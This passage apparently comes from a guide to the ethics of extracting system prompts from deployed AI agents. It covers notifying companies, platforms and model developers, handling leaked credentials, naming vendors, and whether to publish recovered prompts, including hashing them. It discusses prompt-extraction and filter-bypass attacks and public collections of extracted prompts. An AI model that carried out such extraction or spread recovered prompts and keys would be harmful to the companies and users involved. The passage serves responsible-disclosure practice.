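Researchers should first tell the company that wrote the prompt, because it can remove a secret or correct a rule. They should also tell the platform if the same technique gets past its filter on several customers' agents, and may also need to tell the base model's developer if the weakness appears on several platforms. The platform and the developer don't need the company's full prompt to investigate.

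A tester who finds a leaked credential should tell the owner at once, so that the owner can check and replace it. The tester should not try the credential, because using it could mean entering someone else's account. Microsoft's rules similarly told researchers to stop and contact the company if they came across customer data.

Researchers differ in how they notify vendors and whether they name them. Yu and colleagues told OpenAI before they published, while Starkov published before the company behind the hotel assistant had answered him. Liu and colleagues named some of the vendors that replied to them, but the 2026 survey of six platforms withholds their names.

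Hiding names protects vendors but makes the results less useful, because customers can't tell which platform leaked most and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same platform. A reasonable compromise is to withhold each vendor's name until the vendor has had time to respond, then publish it with the date of any fix.

### Whether to publish the recovered text

Publishing a recovered prompt can serve the public. Writesonic's instruction to favour its own products, for example, is useful to a customer who wants an honest comparison. Other researchers can also check a published text against later evidence, as Zheng and colleagues did when Claude Code's source leaked.

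The risks of publishing extracted text depend on whether it contains credentials or personal details, and on whether it is real. If the text is made up, publishing it under a company's name attributes to the company rules it never wrote.

Public collections generally publish prompts in full. JustAsk lists 45 extracted prompts on its website and invites visitors to submit more. Contributors open an issue, a kind of post on a code-hosting site, with the model's name, the recovered text and a consistency score, and the maintainers handle the redaction. But if the repository is public, anyone can read the original post before a maintainer edits it, so contributors should remove keys and personal details before submitting.

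The website also has a disclaimer that the project exists only for academic safety research, responsible disclosure and evaluation, and that misuse is forbidden, but this can't stop a reader from copying a prompt or using it in an attack. The site doesn't mention notifying the companies whose prompts it lists. A high consistency score beside an entry doesn't prove that the prompt is genuine.

Serpa and colleagues avoided most of these problems because they extracted only a secret they had invented. They could print the code and the models' replies without exposing any company's instructions. They also printed a working message for each technique, which helps other researchers repeat the test but gives attackers ready-made wording.

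A public report on a deployed agent can usually describe the recovered rules and quote one or two harmless lines. The full text belongs in the private report to the owner. Publishing the full prompt is easier to justify if the owner agrees or has already published the same text, or if the prompt contains a rule that harms users and a short quotation would mislead readers.

A tester who withholds the recovered text can still prove later what it said by publishing only its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the text changes. Serpa and colleagues used SHA-256, a common hash method, to detect changes in their own records. If the owner later releases the prompt, the tester can reveal the recovered text, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the tester didn't edit the text after publishing the hash. Someone might guess a text as short as the furniture shop's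 and check the guess against the hash, so the tester should add a long random string to the text before hashing it and keep that string private until the text is public.
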